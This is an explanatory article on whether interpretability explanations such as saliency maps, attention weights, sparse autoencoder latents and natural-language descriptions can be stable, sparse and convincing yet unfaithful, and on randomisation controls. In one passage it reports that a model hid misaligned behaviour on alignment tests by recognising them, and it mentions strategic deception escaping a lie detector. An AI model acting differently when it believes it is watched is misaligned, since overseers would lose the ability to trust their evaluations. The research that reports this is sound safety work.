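# Can an explanation of an AI model be stable, sparse and convincing yet unfaithful?

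## What makes an explanation of a model faithful

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. This arithmetic uses numbers called weights, which are set during training, and a large network has billions of them. A person can learn almost nothing from reading the weights about why the network gave a particular answer. The field of interpretability tries to explain why. Its explanations may be maps of the pixels that mattered, lists of concepts active inside the network, or paragraphs of prose. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network computed on the way to its output.

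Faithfulness is hard to observe because researchers rarely have a separate, human-readable record of the model's computation to compare the explanation with. They often judge an explanation by properties that are easier to see, namely whether repeating the procedure gives the same result, whether the explanation is short, and whether it makes sense to a reader. An explanation could in principle have all of these properties and still be wrong about the model.

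### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, and much later work relies on this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, or to the language models that now grade many explanations. An explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It will produce the sort of reasons people give, but nothing in its training guarantees that those reasons match the decisions it is supposed to explain. They worry about a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but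 unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, as a separate dimension of quality. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights are related to how the model decided.

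Legibility, or how easily a person can read and understand an explanation, is also distinct from plausibility. "The classifier relied on a caption in the corner" is legible, but most people looking at a picture of a horse would not find it plausible. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) asks for legibility and faithfulness separately, and adds coverage, which is whether the explanation still holds outside the few examples that suggested it.

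People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Human approval therefore measures plausibility, as does agreement with human answer keys, which record how people think the task should be done. As *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a model that reaches a wrong answer for a bad reason also has a faithful explanation, and that explanation may look poor.

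Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model and leaves things out, so it will diverge from what the model does on some inputs, and a researcher who looks for a counterexample will find one. Jacovi and Goldberg thought the field was putting too much effort into such refutations and called for assessing degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful in one region of inputs but not in another. They left open how to measure this formally.

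*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes measuring the faithfulness of a language model's explanation of its own answer by how much it helps a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. An observer sees the model's answer, with and without the explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly altered question. The score is the gain in accuracy that the explanation provides. This measure is practical and comes in degrees, but it tests only the model's outputs, not how it computes them. Two different computations can agree on every input in a test, and an explanation that describes the wrong one would pass. Research on circuits, the small sub-networks that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour, has the same difficulty. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) lists the field's faithfulness scores, which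 compare a circuit's behaviour with the full model's, among its proxy metrics, so even these scores may not measure faithfulness directly.

### Four kinds of explanation

**Saliency maps.** A saliency map colours each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared maps for two accurate image classifiers, using a method that works backwards through the model and divides the output score among the pixels. For a neural network, the map of a horse picture highlighted the horse and its rider. For an older type of classifier, it highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset carried a source tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older classifier's "horse" prediction weakened considerably, and when they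 pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its answer changed from car to horse. Removing or replacing part of an input or a model to see whether the output changes is known as ablation. Here, ablation supported the older classifier's map, although it looked less sensible than the neural network's.

**Attention weights.** Many language models take a weighted average of the internal vectors $h_t$ that stand for the words of a text, and the weights are there for anyone to read. The model gives each word a score $s_t$, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

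$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t .$$

Shading each word by its attention weight gives an explanation that looks much like a saliency map. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) show a film review that a model scored at 0.01, or almost certainly negative, with the weight on "waste" in "what a waste of time". They go on to dispute the tempting inference that this word produced the score.

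**SAE latents with labels.** An activation is the vector of numbers inside a model at one layer and one position. Its individual entries tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a latent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form. For an activation $x$ and a dictionary of $F$ latents, an encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the active ones:

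$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_{i} \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_{i} .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent can be fully off. The vector $W^{dec}_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ contributes. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{dec}_{i} \rVert_2 \right].$$

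The left-hand term penalises errors in reconstructing the activation $x$. The right-hand term penalises latent activity, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly it favours having few active latents. The penalty multiplies each $f_i$ by the length of its decoder vector because training could otherwise shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen every $W^{dec}_i$ to compensate, avoiding the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Another common design, the TopK SAE, enforces sparsity directly by keeping the $k$ largest activations on each input and setting the rest to zero. No term in the loss above refers to the model's output, so training rewards a sparse, accurate reconstruction of $x$ regardless of how the rest of the network uses $x$.

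Two numbers usually accompany an SAE. L0 is the average number of active latents per input. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation; it equals 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than the mean. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. On average fewer than 300 latents were active on each token (a word or piece of a word), and the explained variance was at least 65%.

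A latent has an index number but no name, so a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most and writes a label. Latent 31164353 of the largest SAE was labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occur on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, so the label fits the strong activations better than the weak ones. Templeton and colleagues distinguish the claim that the concept is present when such a latent is active from the claim that changing the latent changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

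Some explanations are free text, such as a language model's justification of its own answer or a description of activations written by a model trained for that task. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models in which one turns an activation into text and the other turns the text back into the activation. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and read the NLA's description of the activation at the line break. The description repeatedly mentions a rabbit, and the model's next line ended in "rabbit". It also quotes a line about painting in a white jacket, which is nowhere in the prompt. A specific claim that is unsupported by the thing described is a confabulation. A reader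 who had only the description would have no obvious way to tell which detail was confabulated.

### Stability, sparsity and plausibility as proxies

A proxy is a property that researchers measure instead of faithfulness because it is easier to observe. The most common proxies are stability, sparsity and plausibility.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes. The literature uses the word for at least three comparisons, each of which varies a different thing that should not matter.

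**Small changes of input.** *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) takes an input $x$, considers the inputs $x'$ within a small distance $\epsilon$ of it, and looks for the largest change in the explanation $e$ relative to the change in the input:

$$L(x) = \max_{\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}.$$

A high value means near neighbours get very different explanations. The paper tested LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs around one input, and SHAP, which divides an output among input features by averaging their contributions over many combinations. Both gave stable explanations of a linear model and unstable ones of a nonlinear model. A high value counts against an explanation only if the model treats the neighbours alike. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the prediction assumption: on similar inputs,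 a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If a model uses different strategies on two neighbours, faithful explanations of them must differ too.

Rerunning an explanation method on the same model and input changes only the method's own random choices, so the model cannot cause any variation between the explanations. *S-LIME* (2021) applied LIME 100 times to a single prediction on breast cancer data, and only three features appeared consistently.

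SAEs belong under this heading too, although the word "training" invites confusion. The language model stays fixed while the SAE starts afresh from a different random starting point, or seed. Stability across such runs is cross-seed consistency, and it can be low: Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that different seeds shared only 30% of the latents in one SAE of 131,000. To put a number on it, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, match each latent direction $a_i$ in one dictionary with a different partner $a'_j$ in the other, choose the matching $M$ that makes the total similarity as large as possible, and average over the $n$ pairs:

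$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \frac{\lvert \langle a_i, a'_j \rangle \rvert}{\lVert a_i \rVert \, \lVert a'_j \rVert}.$$

The result is a single score for the whole dictionary, and it equals 1 when both runs found the same directions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) instead score each latent by the estimated probability that a similar latent reappears in an independently trained SAE. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues divide the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. They vary the method's settings and also resample the data from which the method computes the circuit.

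Retraining a model can change its explanations. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) found different explanations for networks of identical architecture that differed only in such things as seed or the order of the training data. It checked explanation quality to try to confirm that the differences came from the models and not from the explanation methods. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared these two sources of variation using data on students in four online courses. Importance scores varied widely across five models with different seeds, but much less across five runs of the explainer with different seeds. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) turns this comparison into a protocol, with separate seeds for the model and the explainer.

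Researchers disagree about what it means when an explanation changes after a model is retrained. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) counts such a change against the explanation's faithfulness if the models behave similarly. This relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The assumption looks doubtful because models with identical performance can differ arbitrarily in their internal mechanisms, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes. A method that gave two such differing models the same detailed explanation would be wrong about at least one of them. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) treats a lack of stability as either a failure or a desired property, depending on its cause. A retraining test is therefore weak evidence about faithfulness until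 someone has checked whether the mechanism changed.

Sparsity is how few parts an explanation uses. For an SAE, the usual measure is L0. Saliency maps need a different measure because nearly every pixel gets some score. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) describes counting the scores above a threshold, or computing the entropy of the parts' shares of the total score, which is low when a few parts hold most of it. Suppose a map has four parts. If each has a share of 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, and only one part is above a threshold of 0.05. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) also lists the Gini index, which is often used to measure income inequality. It is 0 for equal shares and approaches 1 as the total becomes concentrated in a few parts. All of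 these measures describe the explanation without checking it against the model.

Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations or by comparing explanations with ones that human annotators produced. For SAE latents, language models do much of this evaluation. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade how well the label of each of their example latents matched roughly 1,000 texts that activate it. An autointerpretability score measures how well a language model uses a latent's label to predict where the latent is active. High plausibility does not rule out error. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites studies in which people often found language models' explanations of themselves persuasive even when the models' answers were wrong.

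### When a proxy counts as evidence

Suppose a researcher finds that an explanation is stable. How far this should raise confidence in its faithfulness depends on how often unfaithful explanations are stable too. A proxy is evidence of faithfulness only so far as unfaithful explanations lack it. This follows from Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds reads

$$\frac{P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{stable})}{P(\text{unfaithful} \mid \text{stable})} = \frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})} \times \frac{P(\text{stable} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{stable} \mid \text{unfaithful})} .$$

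All the evidence is in the last fraction, the likelihood ratio. In an invented example, half of 200 explanations are faithful, and 90% of the faithful ones and 60% of the unfaithful ones are stable.

| | Stable | Unstable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unfaithful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Share faithful | 60% | 20% | 50% |

Finding that an explanation is stable raises the chance that it is faithful from 50% to 60%, while finding that it is unstable lowers the chance to 20%. So even when nine in ten faithful explanations have a property, finding it can add little support, though its absence can be a serious warning. Jacovi and Goldberg reach a similar conclusion about comparisons between similar inputs. They call the prediction assumption "more useful to *disprove*" faithfulness, because one bad case is enough to refute faithfulness, while proving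 it would mean checking an enormous number of inputs.

If only one explanation in five were faithful to begin with, the same finding of stability would raise the chance from 20% to about 27%. The likelihood ratio can also fall to 1, in which case stability is no evidence of faithfulness. For example, a procedure that highlighted the centre of every photograph would be stable under any change of input, seed or model, whether or not its explanations were faithful. The two rates are hard to measure because doing so requires explanations whose faithfulness is already known.

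Stability, sparsity and plausibility together may be no better evidence of faithfulness than any one of them, if a single cause produces all three. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an explanation starts with a 50% chance of being faithful and that each property has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Finding one property raises the chance to 60%. If the three vary independently among faithful explanations and also among unfaithful ones, finding all three multiplies the odds by $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$ and raises the chance to about 77%. If they share a single cause, the second and third add no evidence and the chance stays at 60%.

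*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that could produce a stable, sparse and convincing explanation that is unfaithful. Several methods explain an image classifier by breaking its activations into a small set of concepts, such as a rabbit's head or fur, using a factorisation that favours the directions in which the activations vary most. A few strong patterns can rebuild much of an activation, a reader may well recognise them, and a rerun would probably find them again, but the classifier may not use them. The researchers took images that a classifier had labelled with 100% accuracy, rebuilt the activations from the concepts of one such method, CRAFT, and passed them through the rest of the model. Accuracy on pictures of trains fell to 40%.

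## Three views on what stability, sparsity and readability show

Researchers on all sides accept that a stable, sparse and convincing explanation can still be unfaithful, but they disagree about how much evidence of faithfulness those properties provide. Some treat them as real but fallible evidence. Others give them no weight until someone has run the same method on a control where there is nothing to find, such as a network with random weights. Still others think an explanation should be judged by what people can predict or do with it. Some papers argue for two of these views at once.

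### The proxies as evidence

Song and colleagues argue for stability in SAEs. If two teams train SAEs on the same model and data and get different latents, neither can replicate the other's labels or any circuit built from those latents. Each team's finding might be an accident of its random starting point. A latent that recurs across many runs is less likely to be such an accident. Song and colleagues think this matters most when the training data are private. Outsiders who receive only the dictionary and its labels cannot check the labels against the data, so recurrence is one of the few things that could make them more confident. Labelling latents is also expensive, and if the latents do not recur, researchers have to start again with every new SAE.

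Song and colleagues add that many researchers already assume stability without testing it. People use latents to make a model forget something or to steer it, which means pushing its activations in a chosen direction to change its behaviour. Song and colleagues say these uses assume that the latent is well defined and that another run would also find it. This step seems weaker than the others, because a direction that changes the model's behaviour as intended does so whether or not a second SAE contains it.

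The argument for sparsity starts from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest one. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply this principle to a network's mechanisms. A neuron-by-neuron account would be perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and they expect a shorter one to exist because a network should not need all its mechanisms on any one input. For example, if one mechanism stores the fact that the sky is blue, setting it to zero should change the output only on inputs where the model uses that fact.

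If a hypothetical network had 1,000 mechanisms and used three of them on an input, identifying those three would take about 27 bits, because there are about 166 million possible choices. Recording whether each mechanism was on or off would take 1,000 bits. So if networks do use only a few of their mechanisms on each input, a faithful explanation should be short, and one that needs hundreds of parts on every input has probably divided the network into the wrong parts.

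Braun and colleagues do not rely on shortness alone. Their method splits the network's weights $\theta^*$ into $C$ components $P_c$ that must add up to the original:

$$\theta^* \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c .$$

As few components as possible should reproduce the output on each input, and each component should be simple. The components must also sum to the network's real weights, which is stricter than matching its outputs because different weights can produce the same outputs. In some experiments, the researchers also train the components to reproduce some of the network's intermediate activations, because a few components might otherwise reach the right output by a different computation. They have tried this only on toy models. They also warn that sparsity of activations, which SAEs optimise, may not be a sound proxy for interpretability when pushed to its limit.

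Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give the argument a basis in the philosophy of science. They start from a case in which two groups analysed the same algorithmic task and arrived at mechanisms that each looked valid but contradicted each other. To choose between such explanations they look for "explanatory virtues", by which they mean properties that reliably indicate truth. Simplicity is one. Another is being hard to vary, which they define as sitting at a local maximum of

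$$\log P(x \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $P(x \mid E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data $x$, and $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. An extra part has to improve the fit by more than it adds in complexity. If some small edit raises the total, the original explanation was too easy to change.

The definition of simplicity is less settled. L0 counts an explanation's parts, while description length measures the information needed to state them, so the two can rank explanations differently. An SAE with 34 million latents can have the same L0 as one with 1,000, but naming a single latent takes about 25 bits in the larger dictionary and 10 in the smaller. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) treats sparsity as a special case of preferring the more concise explanation, and finds cases where the sparser explanation is not the more concise one. It also explains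 that researchers use sparsity as a substitute for people's ratings of how understandable a latent is, because training cannot optimise those ratings directly.

The case for readability is that people cannot check an explanation they cannot read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to yield testable predictions before its other virtues count. From the label "Golden Gate Bridge", a reader can predict which inputs should leave a latent inactive and check whether they do. A direction written out as thousands of numbers gives the reader nothing to test. This is a good argument for readability, but only as a precondition for gathering evidence. A false label can be as easy to read as a true one, so a label gains support only by passing the tests it makes possible.

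Those who defend the proxies also acknowledge their limits. Song and colleagues grant that perfect agreement on every latent is hard to reach with real data, and that exploring a single run has value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an explanation can seem plausible and be a complete confabulation. They also suspect that SAE explanations are too easy to adjust, because some latents help to rebuild the activation but have little effect on what the model does next, which makes them in effect free parameters. In their view, simplicity helps to choose between explanations that already describe a causal mechanism and make testable predictions, but it cannot replace either requirement.

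### No evidence without a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to predict emotional content, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form, because several methods return plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random.

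The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on a randomised network. If the explanation of that network looks just as good, then how good an explanation looks is not evidence about the trained network. A randomised network contains no learned mechanism, so any explanation that claims to have found one is false. Researchers can therefore also estimate how often unfaithful explanations are stable or convincing by counting how many of these false explanations are.

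A simple version of the test computes some score $T$ for the explanation of the trained network and scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$ for $B$ randomised copies. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Instead of fully randomising the model, researchers can also use other controls, such as reinitialising a single block of layers, shuffling the labels in the data or using a partly trained version of the model. Each control rules out a different alternative.

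*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar, and regards a deeper problem as more serious. Suppose two pathways in a network are each sufficient to produce an answer. "Pathway A produced it" and "pathway B produced it" are equally short. A method that always returned A would be perfectly stable, and on many tests neither explanation would fit better than the other. To make this precise, the paper treats an explanation $e$ as a small model that answers questions $q$ about the network $\mathfrak{C}$, such as what the output would be if a given activation had a different value. Its error is

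$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[ D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big) \right],$$

where $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, $D$ measures its distance from the true one, and $\mu$ sets which questions to ask and how often. If several incompatible explanations tie for the lowest error, the paper wants researchers to report all of them. It allows simplicity as a way of narrowing the field, but two minimal explanations can be mirror images of each other, and then no preference for simplicity will choose between them. Asking more questions may help. Disabling A and B separately and then together would show that either one is enough.

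Plausibility is criticized more harshly because, until someone has established faithfulness separately, plausibility makes an error more dangerous without making it less likely. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their courtroom example, the judge would probably set aside an unfaithful explanation that made no sense, and would be more likely to act on one that did. They also cite evidence that even experts trust explanations too readily, so expertise offers limited protection.

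In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) discuss systems with two components, a selector that highlights some words of a text and a predictor that sees only those words. Researchers usually call the highlights faithful for that reason. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review of a film about the history of Iran whose writer was disappointed only that the film was so short. The system wrongly classes the review as negative because it has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews. But its selector was trained on highlights made by people, who avoid giving a reason like that. So the selector reaches a negative verdict because of "Iran" but highlights "disappointed" for the predictor. A reader would then think the system had made an innocent mistake, when the cause was a prejudice.

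They therefore argue that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. Whoever gives an explanation wants to persuade, but the person receiving it wants to understand the decision, especially when it is wrong. A system built to persuade works against that understanding. They compare such a system's misleading explanations to lies rather than honest mistakes. The comparison attributes intentions to the system, but training that rewards highlights for resembling human ones is enough to cause the harm without any intent.

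In the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg concede that faithfulness is not sufficient. A selector could encode its verdict in the position of the highlights, early in the text for positive and late for negative, and the predictor could use the position and ignore the words. The highlights would be faithful in the usual sense but useless to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg tested this possibility by giving a separate classifier only the pattern of highlights. For one system, the classifier predicted the verdict on film reviews correctly 69% of the time, against 50% by chance, although this does not prove that the predictor used the pattern. Readers must therefore be able to understand how an explanation conveys its information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise accepts that a correct explanation with too many interacting parts may give people no insight. It also exempts exploratory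 work from its demands.

### Judging an explanation by its use

Paulo and Belrose found that different seeds give different SAE latents, and they question an assumption behind much of this argument, that there is a single objective way to divide a network into features. They prefer to see an SAE as one useful way of dividing the space of activations into categories, which can themselves be divided further. Similarly, a country can be correctly divided into either counties or river basins. Some researchers hoped that SAEs would list every feature in a model, which might let them verify, for instance, that the model will never lie. A useful division that may leave things out cannot support that claim.

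In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by whether it informs decisions outside the field that people would not otherwise have taken. They also argue that a finding that works in a realistic setting is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis that produced it. Interpretability methods must be compared with simple alternatives, such as rewording the prompt or fine-tuning the model, because comparing them only with each other would show how they rank but not whether any of them improves on those alternatives.

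Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes a similar position after disappointing results with SAEs. The company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but the team could not tell what a lower but still substantial error meant for its goals. It learned more by testing predictions. One prediction, that a classifier built from a few SAE latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, turned out to be mostly false.

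The team's favourite success came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction associated with that recognition. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. Even in this case, Google DeepMind notes that it is hard to verify that a change in behaviour is not a side effect of the intervention, and ruling that out requires a control.

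*From Plausible to Actionable* applies the idea to the reasons that language models give for their own answers. It argues that the usual tests of faithfulness do not suit them, because the same model can answer the same question differently on two runs, and removing a comma can change the answer. A test that deletes the words an explanation cites may also fail, because the model falls back on what it learned in training and still predicts a text's sentiment after all the sentiment words are gone. The paper therefore suggests treating a model's stated reasons as arguments to evaluate. In medicine, the model would set out the clinical evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

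Yet the paper also says that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and it calls usefulness a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it. These statements are hard to reconcile with the suggestion that an explanation's value lies in something other than revealing how the model reached its answer. The best way to reconcile them may be to ask what the reader intends to do with the explanation. A doctor can check the cited evidence against the patient's records without knowing how the model produced the argument, but a developer who wants to repair the model has to know what caused the output. The paper offers no experiments showing how often each situation arises.

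Critics reply that usefulness can mislead just as the proxies can. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine highlights that improve people's decisions but have nothing to do with the model's reasoning, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it has no control. Orgad and colleagues concede much of this. They keep faithfulness among their criteria, and test it by changing the components named in the explanation and checking that the predicted effect follows and unrelated behaviour stays the same. They also ask for consistency across seeds, and admit that for many lines of research there is not yet decisive evidence that interpretability beats simpler methods.

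### The points in dispute

**Does each proxy separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones?** Song and colleagues' argument for stability rules out accidents of a particular seed, but not errors that the method or the data would produce on every run. Researchers often set the level of sparsity in advance. A TopK SAE keeps $k$ latents whether or not the model uses them, so L0 alone cannot distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one, although the quality of the explanation at that sparsity might. Plausibility could help only if the people judging it knew something about the model beyond the explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg deny that they do.

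**Is there a better test?** Comparing a model with a copy that has random weights exposes explanations that ignore what the model learned, but many incompatible explanations could pass this test. Intervening on the model is a stricter test, but Google DeepMind objects that networks compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes the result harder to interpret. *From Plausible to Actionable* also questions tests that alter inputs. If every direct test is this unreliable, there is a stronger case for treating stability, sparsity and readability as fallible signs among several, and for judging explanations by how useful they are. If some tests work well, these properties are at most a quick way to decide which explanations to test.

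**Do the proxies still indicate faithfulness after selection?** SAE training rewards sparsity, and training a selector to imitate human highlights rewards plausibility. Song and colleagues want researchers to use consistency when choosing between SAEs, and in their experiments they picked the settings that scored highest on it. Selecting for stability could help if the methods that give stable explanations also tend to give faithful ones. But it could also make unfaithful explanations stable. If it made 95% of both faithful and unfaithful explanations stable, stability would no longer be evidence of faithfulness. Measures of usefulness face the same risk, as Google DeepMind acknowledges. For example, a lie detector that caught only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark but miss all strategic deception.

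## Saliency maps that look the same after the model is randomised

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating an analysis on a network with random weights as a control. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already applied this control to saliency maps of image classifiers in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. Some popular methods produced maps that hardly changed when the weights were randomised.

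### The randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts at the final layer, which scores each class, and randomises one layer after another back towards the input until no learned weights remain. Layer-by-layer randomisation replaces the weights of one layer at a time and keeps the others as trained, which isolates that layer's influence on the map. They applied both methods to Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and to two small networks that recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset.

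In a fuller paper later that year, the group also randomised the training data. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to reproduce more than 95% of them. The networks could do this only by memorising, and they did no better than chance on new images. A network trained on the true labels has learned something about digits that these networks have not, so a faithful method should produce different maps for the two kinds of network.

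The researchers compared maps by eye and with several similarity measures. Rank correlation measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance, with the scores' plus and minus signs either kept or ignored. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Another measure compares the directions of the edges in the maps. To calibrate the measures, the researchers compared real maps with random noise, and every measure came out close to zero.

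The simplest method tested, the gradient, scores each pixel by how much a small change to it would change the class score. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network to draw a coarser map. Both methods passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that gives much cleaner pictures, failed both the weight test and the label test, as did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. For one network trained on X-rays of children's bones, guided backpropagation produced a map virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

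These pictures probably make the problem look worse than it is. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in the group's code that had kept the guided maps identical even after the randomisation reached the early layers. In their own maps, guided backpropagation still ignored the final layer, and they point out that a method cannot explain a prediction faithfully if it ignores the layer that makes it.

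Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. A person who sees the outline of a bird next to the prediction "bird" may assume the outline shows why the model made that prediction, which the researchers call a risk of confirmation bias.

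An edge detector has every property that researchers use as a proxy for faithfulness. It gives the same output when someone reruns it or retrains the classifier, it marks only a small part of most pictures, and people recognise what it draws. But its output contains no information about the classifier because, like the imagined procedure that always highlights the centre of a photograph, it doesn't use the model. Retraining cannot reveal this if it leaves the classifier's mechanism intact, because a faithful map should then stay the same too. Randomising the model can reveal it, because a faithful map should change when the mechanism is gone, while the edge detector's output stays the same.

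### Why some maps barely depend on the model

Adebayo and colleagues showed how a network with random weights can draw edges. Their example slides a single 3×3 filter $w$ over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of the total at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In an even patch of sky, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At the boundary between sky and roof some of the values differ, and the gradient stands out. The filter can consist of random numbers and the boundary will still tend to show.

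Guided backpropagation can roughly reproduce the input image. To compute an ordinary gradient, a program passes a signal backwards from the class score to the pixels and blocks it at every unit that was inactive in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever it is negative. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that the resulting map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain, when a small convolutional network (one that slides filters over the image) has random weights and enough filters.

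Their proof rests on averaging. Take one patch $y$ of the image and many random filters $w$. A filter is active on the patch only if $w^\top y > 0$, so the active filters all lean towards $y$. Their sideways components cancel, and the average is proportional to the patch itself:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,w \mid w^\top y > 0\,\right] \propto y .$$

Guided backpropagation lets through only positive signals, so it adds the active filters together with positive weights and recovers the patch. Doing the same for every patch recovers the image. The ordinary gradient uses both positive and negative weights, which cancel, so it gives noise in a random network.

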